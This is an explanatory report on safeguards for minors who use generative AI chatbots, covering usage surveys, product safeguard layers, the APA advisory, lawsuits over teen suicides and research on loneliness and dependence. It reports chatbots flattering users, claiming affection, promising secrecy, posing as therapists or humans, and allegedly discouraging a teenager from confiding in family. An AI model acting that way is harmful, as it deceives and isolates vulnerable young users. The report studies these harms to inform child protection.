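# Safeguards for minors who use generative AI chatbots: simulated relationships, privacy defaults, persuasion and enforcement

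## Chatbots, young users and the bodies that recommend safeguards

A generative AI chatbot is a program that writes or speaks its own replies, using a model trained on large amounts of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such programs widely known. Children and teenagers also began using them, mostly in products designed for adults. A safeguard here is any feature, setting or rule that makes a chatbot treat a user under 18 differently, such as a limit on what it remembers or a refusal to play a romantic partner. Since 2025, psychologists, paediatricians, child-safety groups and legislators have set out the safeguards they want from operators, the companies that make chatbots available to the public.

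General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, draft text and help with homework. Companion chatbots maintain a social or emotional relationship with the user. On Character.AI, Replika or Nomi, the user talks to a character whose name and personality stay the same from day to day. According to the ABA Journal, California's law on companion chatbots covers systems that give humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

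Whether a chatbot is a companion depends on how it is used as well as on the product. A 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT about her day every night has a companion, whatever the company calls it. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report from an American nonprofit that rates media for families, defines "AI companion" to include ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers use them that way. According to The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory on mental health use also groups companion and general-purpose chatbots together. Anyone writing a rule for "companion chatbots" therefore has to decide whether it applies to a list of products or to a kind of behavior.

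### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Most of the numbers come from five American surveys. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, published the newest on 27 October 2026 in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) uses a separate poll from March of that year and gives more detail on what young people use AI for. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) uses a poll from autumn 2025. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, gathered answers through schools. It described its sample in *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported the results. The fifth is the 2025 companion survey.

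| Survey (all United States) | Fieldwork | Sample | Have used a chatbot | Social or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026 | 1,211, ages 9–17 | Nearly half of ages 9–12; 73% of 13-year-olds (chatbot or companion) | – |
| Common Sense Media, AI survey | 18–26 March 2026 | 1,204, ages 9–17 | 67% (58% of ages 9–12, 71% of 13–15, 77% of 16–17) | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems |
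| The Jed Foundation | October 2025 – April 2026 | More than 5,500 students in 21 schools and districts | 90% | Nearly two-thirds use it for schoolwork and also for company or when in distress |
| Pew Research Center | 25 September – 9 October 2025 | 1,458, ages 13–17 | 64% | 16% have had casual conversations |
| Common Sense Media, companion survey | April–May 2025 | 1,060, ages 13–17 | – | 72% have used an AI companion; 52% do so at least a few times a month |

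The percentages differ between surveys. The Jed Foundation surveyed students in schools and districts enrolled with it rather than a random sample of the country, so its 90% is probably higher than the national rate. Common Sense Media's two 2026 polls give different figures for 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% and "nearly half". This may be because the October release describes use in free time, while the March poll also counted AI on school devices. On either figure, a large share of children use chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular products.

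Among the young people in the March poll who used AI of any kind, the most common uses were fun (89%) and schoolwork (85%), while 57% had used it for information about their health or body and 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it. The share who had discussed feelings or personal problems with it rose with age, from 29% of those aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 5% of everyone Common Sense Media polled would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a friend or an adult. Pew got a smaller number because it asked a narrower question. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 12% of the teenagers Pew surveyed had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

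The figure campaigners quote most, that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion, needs careful interpretation because it is higher than the 64% who told Pew a few months later that they had used any chatbot at all. Both figures can be right only if the two polls used different definitions. Robb, who co-wrote the companion survey, puts the share of teenagers who use companions for social interaction and relationships at 33%. Only a minority seem to use dedicated companion apps, so a minor who confides in a chatbot is probably using a general-purpose one. iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025) relays Pew's ranking, in which Character.AI comes fifth, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. When Common Sense Media asked in March 2026 which AI tool young people used most, 40% named ChatGPT, and no dedicated companion app appeared among the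 categories it reported.

Comparable figures from other countries are scarce. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, polled nearly 3,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Its *Recommendations for Industry* reports that about a third of the Americans and Brazilians frequently used chatbots to role-play, express thoughts and feelings or socialise, compared with fewer than a quarter of the French.

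### Where a safeguard can sit in a product

A chatbot service consists of several pieces of software and some people, though it looks like one program on the screen, and any of these parts can provide a safeguard. Suppose a 14-year-old opens a general-purpose chatbot at eleven at night and types, "You're the only one who gets me. I can't face school tomorrow. Promise you won't tell Mum."

Account settings take effect before the user types anything. If the operator has recorded or estimated the user's age as 14, the account can start in a teenage mode with romantic role-play off and a time limit on. If a false birth date on the account puts the user's age at 19, every later step will treat the user's message as an adult's.

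An input filter, usually a smaller program, then scores each message for signs of trouble such as self-harm or sexual content. "I can't face school tomorrow" is hard to score because it may mean an unfinished essay or something much worse. A threshold low enough to catch it will also interrupt many teenagers who are only tired, but a higher one will let the message through.

Persistent memory lets a chatbot use earlier conversations to shape later ones, instead of starting each one from nothing. This can change how the chatbot interprets the same message. For example, the software may add a stored note that the user has mentioned not sleeping for a week, which makes the message more worrying and could prompt a more careful answer. Stored notes also let the chatbot ask about the user's friends by name, which strengthens the impression that only the chatbot understands the user.

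The model then receives the message with the operator's standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt. The user normally never sees this prompt. For a teenager's account, the operator might use it to tell the model not to claim feelings for the user, not to promise secrecy, and to bring up a trusted adult when the user seems upset.

How well the model follows those instructions depends on its training, in which the developer makes some kinds of reply more likely than others. A model rewarded mainly for pleasing people might well produce the promise. With different training, the model would more likely reply that it is a computer program, is glad to help with tomorrow, and would like to know what is wrong at school. The Digital Wellness Lab advises against chatbot phrases such as "what I see happening here", which imply perception and clinical insight that the product lacks.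 It prefers "here's what you've described".

An output filter checks the draft reply before the user sees it. If the model has written "I promise, this stays between us", the filter can block the sentence and trigger another draft. The interface then displays the reply that passes. It can also show a label saying that the user is talking to a machine, a suggestion to stop for the night, and a button that opens a helpline or a message to a parent.

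The last safeguard is human review. When a filter flags a conversation as dangerous, a trained reviewer can read it and decide whether to contact a parent or the emergency services. Reviewers can weigh context that a filter misses, but they are slower and more expensive than software, and a teenager may not expect a stranger to read the conversation.

Many operators rent a model from another developer, so they can write the standing instructions, choose the filters and design the interface, but have little say over the training. Different layers of safeguards also miss different risks. A filter that judges one message at a time can catch an explicit threat but miss an attachment that has grown over three months of harmless messages. Limits on memory and on what the model may claim about itself are better suited to that problem.

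### The American Psychological Association's advisory

The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States, published its health advisory *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* on 3 June 2025. Mitch Prinstein, the association's chief of psychology, led the work with a panel of outside researchers. The panel included Dorothy Espelage, who studies bullying (UNC School of Education, *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails*, 2025), and Linda Charmaraman (Wellesley Centers for Women, *Talking to AI*). Another member, the Brown University psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, later went through the advisory's ten recommendations one by one (Nesi, *What should we do about kids and AI?*).

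The panel defined adolescents as people aged roughly 10 to 25, which includes many legal adults. It added that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence". This weakens the case for products that switch modes on a user's 18th birthday. It also weakens the case for a single teenage mode, since advice that suits a 16-year-old may not suit a 12-year-old, as Kaminske points out in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*.

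The panel believes adolescents need different systems from adults, chiefly because they respond differently to a machine that behaves like a person. They are less likely to question whether a chatbot is accurate or what it is for, and they may have trouble telling simulated empathy from real understanding. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the advisory's prediction of "heightened trust in, and susceptibility to, influence from AI-generated characters", especially those that pose as friends or mentors. Time with a chatbot may also crowd out the friendships in which young people learn to get along with others. Prinstein told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that adolescence brings more developmental change than any period except infancy (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

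The panel also wanted developers to design for young people from the start. It argued that social media companies had built their products for adults, and that protections came only years after teenagers began using them.

Much of this is inference. Psychologists have studied adolescent friendship and susceptibility to influence for decades, but in June 2025 they had few studies of adolescents with chatbots, so the panel extrapolated from the older research. One member acknowledged in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* that "we are still learning", and the last of the panel's ten recommendations is for long-term studies that could separate cause from effect. Prinstein told the Senate that psychologists already know enough about development to justify acting. That is a reasonable case for precaution, but it does not establish that any particular safeguard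 works.

The panel addressed several of its recommendations to developers. For simulated relationships, it asked for features that prevent exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real friendships, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a bot and suggestions to seek out other people. Developers can implement these through the interface and the chatbot's standing instructions. The panel also asked for protective defaults for privacy, content and the length of interaction, which would apply to every teenager who never changes the settings. Finally, it wanted systems for young people to be trained on age-appropriate data, which only the model's developer can arrange.

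Kaminske lists four further demands under the same heading: transparency about how the system works, less persuasive design, human oversight and support, and rigorous testing. Persuasive design means features that change what users do, especially ones that make them stay longer or come back. The panel also asked companies to limit using adolescents' data for advertising, selling it to third parties, and using it for anything beyond the purpose they collected it for. It had the same concern about biometric and neural data from newer devices, which can give clues to a person's mental state. Other recommendations cover warnings on health information, the misuse of young people's images and voices, ways to report bad content, and parental controls that parents are able to use.

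Most of the advisory's recommendations give a general direction without specifying amounts, so an engineer who accepted all of them would still have to make most of the design decisions. "Regular" reminders could come every ten messages or every three hours, and a daily greeting might count as persuasive design or as ordinary politeness.

### Safer access or no access

Other bodies identify much the same problems. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* is for doctors who advise families. It warns that companion chatbots hold users' attention through flattery and validation, so young people may mistake them for true friends and withdraw from real ones. It also reports Common Sense Media's conclusion that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, Nomi or Replika.

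UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bases its recommendations on children's rights. The third edition of its guidance, which UNRIC's *UNICEF: Guidance on AI and children* outlines, sets ten requirements for governments and companies and adds material on AI companions. Two of the ten are to include children and to prepare them for developments in AI, which suggests that UNICEF expects children to keep using it. UNICEF's separate paper *When AI becomes a friend* urges regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and notes that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specific to chatbots.

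Common Sense Media takes a stricter position. It assessed companion apps with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, and by July 2025 it was backing legislation to ban AI companions for minors. Its *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) repeats the position: "AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18."

In November 2025, a coalition of children's safety, family and consumer groups also concluded that humanlike companions are dangerous by design and that minors should not use them at all. Its members include the conservative think tank American Compass, Fairplay and The Anxious Generation, the group around the author Jonathan Haidt, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). More than 50 organisations had signed an earlier, separate declaration by May 2025, according to *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech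 Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids* (Lucas, 2025). That declaration objects to companion AI because it "by its nature, deceives minors by seeking to meet their social needs", as quoted in The Daily Signal.

The APA panel and the advocates of a ban agree that a chatbot's human manner is a hazard for young people, that companies should not design chatbots to keep people using them for longer, and that children's data needs protection. They disagree about whether better design can fix the problem. Developers can reduce harm that comes from particular behaviour, such as flattery, sexual content or a bad answer to a suicidal teenager, without losing the benefits. But if the relationship itself is harmful, making the companion polite, testing it well and having it remind users every hour that it is a machine would leave the attachment in place. The APA leans towards the view that the harm lies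 in particular behaviour. In the UNC School of Education's report on the advisory, Prinstein called AI "neither inherently good nor bad", and the panel encouraged its use for brainstorming, summarising and study.

The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds. Common Sense Media and the November coalition object to chatbots acting as companions, so a homework helper can pass their test. The difficult case, and the common one judging by the usage figures, is a lonely teenager who uses a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant. To keep ChatGPT or Gemini from becoming a companion, an operator has to stop the model from claiming affection, limit what it remembers and point the user towards other people. The APA panel asked for much the same. Both policies also require the operator to know which users are minors.

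The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is among those that object to bans altogether. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that families differ and that good parental controls fit those differences better than one rule for everybody. That is a fair point about a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, but relying on parental controls alone would put a heavy burden on parents. The panel member who wrote in Scientific American said of leaving the job to parents alone, "It's not a fair fight." In the March 2026 poll, 44% of young people told Common Sense Media that no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely, and Nesi, who supports parental controls, finds many of the existing ones hard to use.

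This advice is not binding, and the APA, the paediatricians, UNICEF and the coalitions have no power over software companies. Parents, doctors and teachers can follow the parts meant for them at once, but recommendations to developers take effect only if a company adopts them or a legislature writes them into law.

In October 2025, facing a growing number of lawsuits from families, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but the announcement raised questions about how the company would check ages. Companies can also reverse their own policies at any time, which is one reason campaigners have gone to legislatures. American states considered around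 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

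## Which harms the safeguards address, and how strong the evidence is

Choosing safeguards starts with a risk assessment, which means listing the possible harms and judging how likely and how serious each one is and how good the evidence for it is. The appendix to Prinstein's written testimony to the Senate subcommittee in September 2025 lists thirteen harms, each with a principle from psychology and a policy that Congress could adopt.

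### The harms in Prinstein's testimony

The table condenses that appendix. The last column is a separate judgement of whether each policy could prevent its harm.

| Harm | Psychological principle | Policy | Could it prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ages 0–6** | | | |
| AI toys disrupt the bond with caregivers | Secure attachment underlies later development | Age-appropriate design; testing before release | Partly; short tests miss slow effects |
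| Children believe the toy is a real friend | Young children attribute human qualities to objects | Persistent disclosure that the toy is AI | Weakly; it informs the parent more than the child |
| Toys teach in ways unsuited to the age | Children need structured help | Independent testing before release | Yes, if toys that fail stay off the market |
| Biased or unsafe content shapes a child's views | Children absorb the models around them | Open training data, for audits | Indirectly |
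| A toy mishandles a child's report of abuse | Adults have a duty to protect and report | Human oversight; protocols for disclosures | Yes |
| Children do not learn that AI can be wrong | Questioning information is a learned skill | Literacy programmes | Partly, through education |
| **Ages 10–25** | | | |
| Chatbots replace practice with people | Strong appetite for social reward, weak impulse control | Literacy programmes on healthy relationships | Education only |
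| Agreeable chatbots give a poor model of relationships | Identity forms through honest feedback | Long-term research | Research only |
| Chatbots trick teenagers into thinking they are human | Deception exploits the need for connection | Ban on deceptive design; disclosure | Yes, as regards the deception |
| Chatbots pose as therapists | Teenagers may trust AI over qualified adults | Ban on posing as a licensed professional | Largely |
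| **Society** | | | |
| Companies build profiles from minors' confidences | Adolescents cannot give informed consent to complex data practices | Private defaults; ban on selling youth data | Largely |
| Deepfakes misuse a person's likeness | Likeness is part of identity | Legal protection against non-consensual use | Partly, by deterrence |
| People lose a shared sense of what is real | Opaque systems erode trust | Transparency; a right to "mental privacy" | Doubtful |

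The policies for adolescents vary in how well they fit the harms they target. A ban on chatbots posing as licensed therapists addresses its harm directly, because an operator can forbid the claim and an outsider can check for it. Prinstein's example is a Character.AI "psychologist" that had held millions of chats with people seeking support. The ban on deceptive design is similar because it can also prohibit specific claims. Prinstein describes a chatbot that breaks off a chat by saying its parents are calling it to dinner.

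A teenager who knows she is talking to a program can still give up her evenings to it. The table lists only literacy lessons for that harm, and only research for the effects of a companion that is always agreeable. Both are worth funding, but neither changes the chatbot itself. Prinstein's recommendations include "safe-by-default" settings that limit features built to maximise engagement and let caregivers set boundaries. These settings are a closer match, but the appendix doesn't pair them with either harm.

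The appendix also has no row for suicide or self-harm among adolescents, although bereaved parents testified at the same hearing. The closest rows cover fake therapists and toys that mishandle a report of abuse, so an operator who used the appendix as a checklist would miss the most serious risk. Sexual content for teenagers has no row either.

Some of the claims behind the table are less well supported than they sound. Several sources are preprints or preliminary data, according to a footnote. Prinstein also told the senators that, according to emerging research, young people are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. But the works cited for this are a study of adolescents' social media use and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 poll, very few young people said they would turn to a chatbot first, which suggests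 the opposite.

### Three deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Much of the pressure for new laws has come from parents who lost a child to suicide after months of chatbot use.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died in November 2023. Her parents sued Character.AI in September 2025. Their complaint alleges that she repeatedly told one of the company's characters that she was thinking of suicide, and that the product neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone. Character.AI replied that it takes users' safety very seriously and has invested heavily in it.

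Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleges that the chatbots drew him into emotional and sexual conversations, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that the product responded dangerously when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI expressed its condolences, announced new safety features and contested the claims. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so a court is unlikely to rule on what caused his death.

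Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that he went on to discuss suicide with the chatbot for months, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information it should have withheld. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its court filing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before using it, and that he had evaded its safeguards. The company had earlier acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

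Nobody disputes that these teenagers had confided in chatbots before they died, but there is disagreement about whether the chatbots contributed to their deaths. Most of the public evidence consists of excerpts chosen by the families' lawyers. Allegations can also come to be treated as fact as people repeat them. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, an opinion article for paediatricians by Nagata, Memon and colleagues, describes what is evidently Raine's case without naming him. It states as fact that ChatGPT at times deterred him from seeking help, although the headline of the news report it cites uses the word "alleges".

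In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three further lawsuits, all against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in these suits are also allegations.

### What case reports, surveys and trials can show

A single case can show that a product failed, but not how often such failures happen or whether a child who died would have lived without the chatbot. If a 13-year-old tells a chatbot she wants to die and it keeps talking without ever mentioning a helpline, its operator should fix that whether or not a court finds that the chatbot caused her death.

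The same limits apply to "AI-related psychosis", meaning delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen around the time of chatbot use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found mainly case reports, theory and one-off surveys. In one survey of 1,003 young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of intensive use. That could mean that chatbots contribute to delusions, or that people prone to delusions talk to chatbots more.

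Cross-sectional surveys, which question people once, are better at showing how common something is than what causes it. Hinduja and Patchin's survey of 3,466 American adolescents is one of the largest on harm from chatbots. Nagata and colleagues report that 47.1% of respondents described at least one harm, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to hurt themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported these experiences more often than older ones. The figures rely on teenagers' memories, and some teenagers may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. Even if only a tenth of the self-harm reports were accurate, chatbots would have encouraged more than one in a hundred of the adolescents surveyed to hurt themselves.

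In a one-off survey, the Jed Foundation found that students who turn to AI when they are in distress report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. A survey of this kind cannot show which came first. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, told NPR that the data do not show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to AI.

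Such a pattern can be misleading. Suppose a school has 500 students, of whom 100 are lonely. Of the lonely students, 40 confide in a chatbot, and so do 40 of the other 400. Half of the 80 students who confide in a chatbot are then lonely, compared with 60 of the remaining 420, or about 14%. A survey would find that the confiders were more than three times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot made nobody lonely and the gap arose only because lonely students were more likely to turn to it.

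In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people again months later, so they can see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The results can still mislead if something else, such as a move to a new town, causes both. Randomized trials address this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. But trials are usually short, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign lonely 13-year-olds to a year with a simulated romantic partner. That is one reason the stronger studies mostly involve adults.

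### Does chatbot use cause loneliness and dependence?

The best available evidence suggests that distress in minors tends to precede dependence on AI. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to be dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. A wish to escape explained part of the link between distress and later dependence. The adolescents were Chinese, and the study appeared in 2024, before many of today's more fluent and personalised products.

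A survey of Danish high school students, covered in the same review, fits that account. Students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and had less support from other people than those who used them for practical tasks or not at all. They said they turned to chatbots because of bad moods, loneliness and the need to confide in someone.

Newer work on minors may complicate this. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then add to their troubles. Her group's study of middle school students in one state is awaiting publication. Nagata and colleagues also think a two-way relationship is plausible, but they consider the evidence stronger that symptoms come before heavy use than that heavy use makes symptoms worse.

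Studies that have followed adults for about a year are more worrying, though not consistent. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on connection. Because the findings depend so much on the measure, neither should be the sole basis for a policy.

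*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, the product in two of the lawsuits. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can fully make up for losing nearly two-thirds of a sample.

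Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. The researchers compared similar users to separate the app's effect from other influences. After taking up the app, users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison may not fully account for people downloading a companion just as their lives are getting worse.

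#### The randomized trials

The best-known trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

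The two versions of the paper report different effects of those assignments. In the March 2025 text, for a given amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. The other version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The trial therefore does not give designers good grounds for choosing a voice or a topic.

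In both versions, people who used the chatbot more did worse. In the March text, more daily use was associated with worse results on every measure, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. Participants chose how long they talked, so this finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomized. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone having a bad month might still have both talked more and ended up lonelier.

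Average loneliness across the whole group also fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain the decrease.

Little of this carries over directly to minors. The participants' average age was 39.9, about half had full-time jobs, and most had never used a companion chatbot. They used the chatbot for an average of just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. A teenager who spends two hours every night with a character is far outside that range. The trial gives operators questionnaires they could adapt for younger people and a reason to watch their heaviest users, but they can't use its results to estimate how much harm to expect in a 14-year-old.

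A more direct test of whether chatbots add to loneliness is to have people stop using them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that people who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group. The fall was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they usually spent with AI each day made no difference. This is hard to square with Fang's trial, which found a link between loneliness and daily time. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. This is the best evidence so far that chatbot use can itself add to loneliness, and researchers should repeat the experiment with teenagers.

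Not every trial has found harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with a control group. Four weeks after the trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Participants who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people.

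#### What dependence looks like to teenagers

None of those trials describes what dependence is like for the person who has it. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keywords to find posts about attachment and overuse, and a language model to pick out those that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written. They obtained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

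The writers described comfort, recognition and a place to practise difficult conversations. They also described being unable to stop, falling behind at school and replacing friends with the chatbot. Some complained that characters had become romantic or sexual against their wishes. Others grieved when an update changed a companion's personality or the service went down. Many felt guilty or obligated towards the program even though they knew it was artificial, so the literacy lessons in Prinstein's table may not be enough.

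The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers used keywords that selected posts about attachment and distress. They also relied on a language model to guess which posts were by teenagers. When they checked it on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

The APA panel was concerned that chatbots crowd out friendships. Thao Ha of Arizona State University and her colleagues have since called this "relational displacement", according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). They argue that taking hard conversations to a chatbot limits the growth of relationship skills that help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness. Testing this would require studies lasting years.

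*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, March 2026) reaches a similar view, drawing on interviews with specialists and AI companies, a two-day workshop and a session at the Paris Peace Forum that included OpenAI and Google. The experts agreed that unconditional validation and simulated intimacy were among the riskiest design choices. Their agreement is useful where trials are missing, but it is informed opinion and adds no new data. The report acknowledges this, and notes that models can change so fast that findings go out of date within months. It argues against waiting for long-term studies before acting.

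### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that chatbots help or hurt minors comes from schoolwork. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a large field experiment in high school mathematics. Students with access to a GPT-4 tutor did better on practice problems. Once they lost access, those who had used an ordinary ChatGPT-style interface did worse than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this. The effect therefore depended on how the designers limited the same model, which supports the APA's view that design matters.

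Young people's mood is also linked to how they use chatbots. In one study of young adults that Nagata and colleagues cite, those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. As with the correlations about harm, the cause may run the other way, since curious, contented people may simply be more likely to use AI to learn.

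A *JAMA Pediatrics* survey, summarised in ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, found that 19.1% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Almost 92% of them found the advice helpful. Nearly two-thirds had told nobody about it, so for some of them the chatbot may have been the only source of support. The researchers caution that feeling helped is not the same as getting better. The same caution applies to teenagers' reports that a chatbot harmed them.

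The figures from England are much lower. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed there had used a chatbot for mental health support. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and the researchers concluded that AI was adding to other sources of help more than replacing them. If that is right, cutting off access would hurt those with the fewest alternatives most.

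Neugnot-Cerioli cites a meta-analysis which found that conversational programs can reduce depression and distress in some settings, though the results varied widely and most studies were short. Many of those programs were built for treatment and tested under clinical supervision, so the result is weak evidence about Character.AI or ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students in which companions may have served as a lifeline for those in acute distress. A student's account of a chatbot stopping a suicide attempt deserves to be taken seriously, as does a parent's account of one encouraging an attempt, but individual accounts don't show how often either happens.

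Chatbots may also have less obvious benefits. Nagata and colleagues suggest in their opinion article that chatbots might replace time spent scrolling through upsetting news and could give teenagers easier access to health information. Interviews with people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder suggest that some use AI to start tasks and plan their day. Nobody has measured how large these benefits are among minors.

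### A worked example: the homework chatbot that students confide in

Suppose a company supplies a homework chatbot to 20,000 students aged 13 to 17, with no characters or romantic mode and marketing that mentions only schoolwork. Some students will confide in it anyway. About 600 will ask it for mental health support if they behave like the adolescents surveyed in England, and about 3,800 will if they behave like the Americans in the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey. The true number may be lower if students suspect that teachers can read their messages. In either case, the company cannot treat confiding as a rare misuse.

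The next table ranks the main harms for this product. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and another assessor could reasonably rate some harms differently.

| Rank and harm | Likelihood | Severity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A dangerous reply to a suicidal student | Low in any one chat, high across 20,000 students | Extreme | Moderate that chatbots fail this way; weak on how often it leads to a death |
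| 2. A student relies on the chatbot in place of people | Moderate among lonely or anxious students, low among others | Serious | Moderate that distress leads to reliance; mixed on whether reliance adds to distress |
| 3. Students learn less because the chatbot does the work | High | Moderate | Strong, from a field experiment with high school students |
| 4. Private confidences reach someone the student did not expect | Unknown; depends on who can read and keep the chats | Moderate to serious | Weak on frequency, though the route to harm is clear |
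| 5. Flattery hardens a bad decision or prolongs a quarrel | High | Usually mild | Moderate, from short experiments |
| 6. Agreement strengthens a student's delusions | Very low | Extreme | Weak, mostly case reports |

Suicide comes first because it is so severe and because the company can be sure of encountering it. In the US government's 2023 survey of high school students, about one in five said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. That would be roughly 4,000 of the 20,000 students. Even if very few of them mention it to a homework program, the company needs to prepare a response before launch. It needs one even without proof that chatbots cause suicide, because a student in danger needs help whatever the cause.

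Reliance ranks above lost learning, although the evidence for lost learning is better. A student who has leaned on the chatbot for algebra can usually catch up, but one who has stopped talking to friends may find it harder to recover. A head teacher could reasonably put lost learning first, arguing that it will affect far more students. The company can act on lost learning with some confidence because the mathematics experiment tested a remedy as well as the problem.

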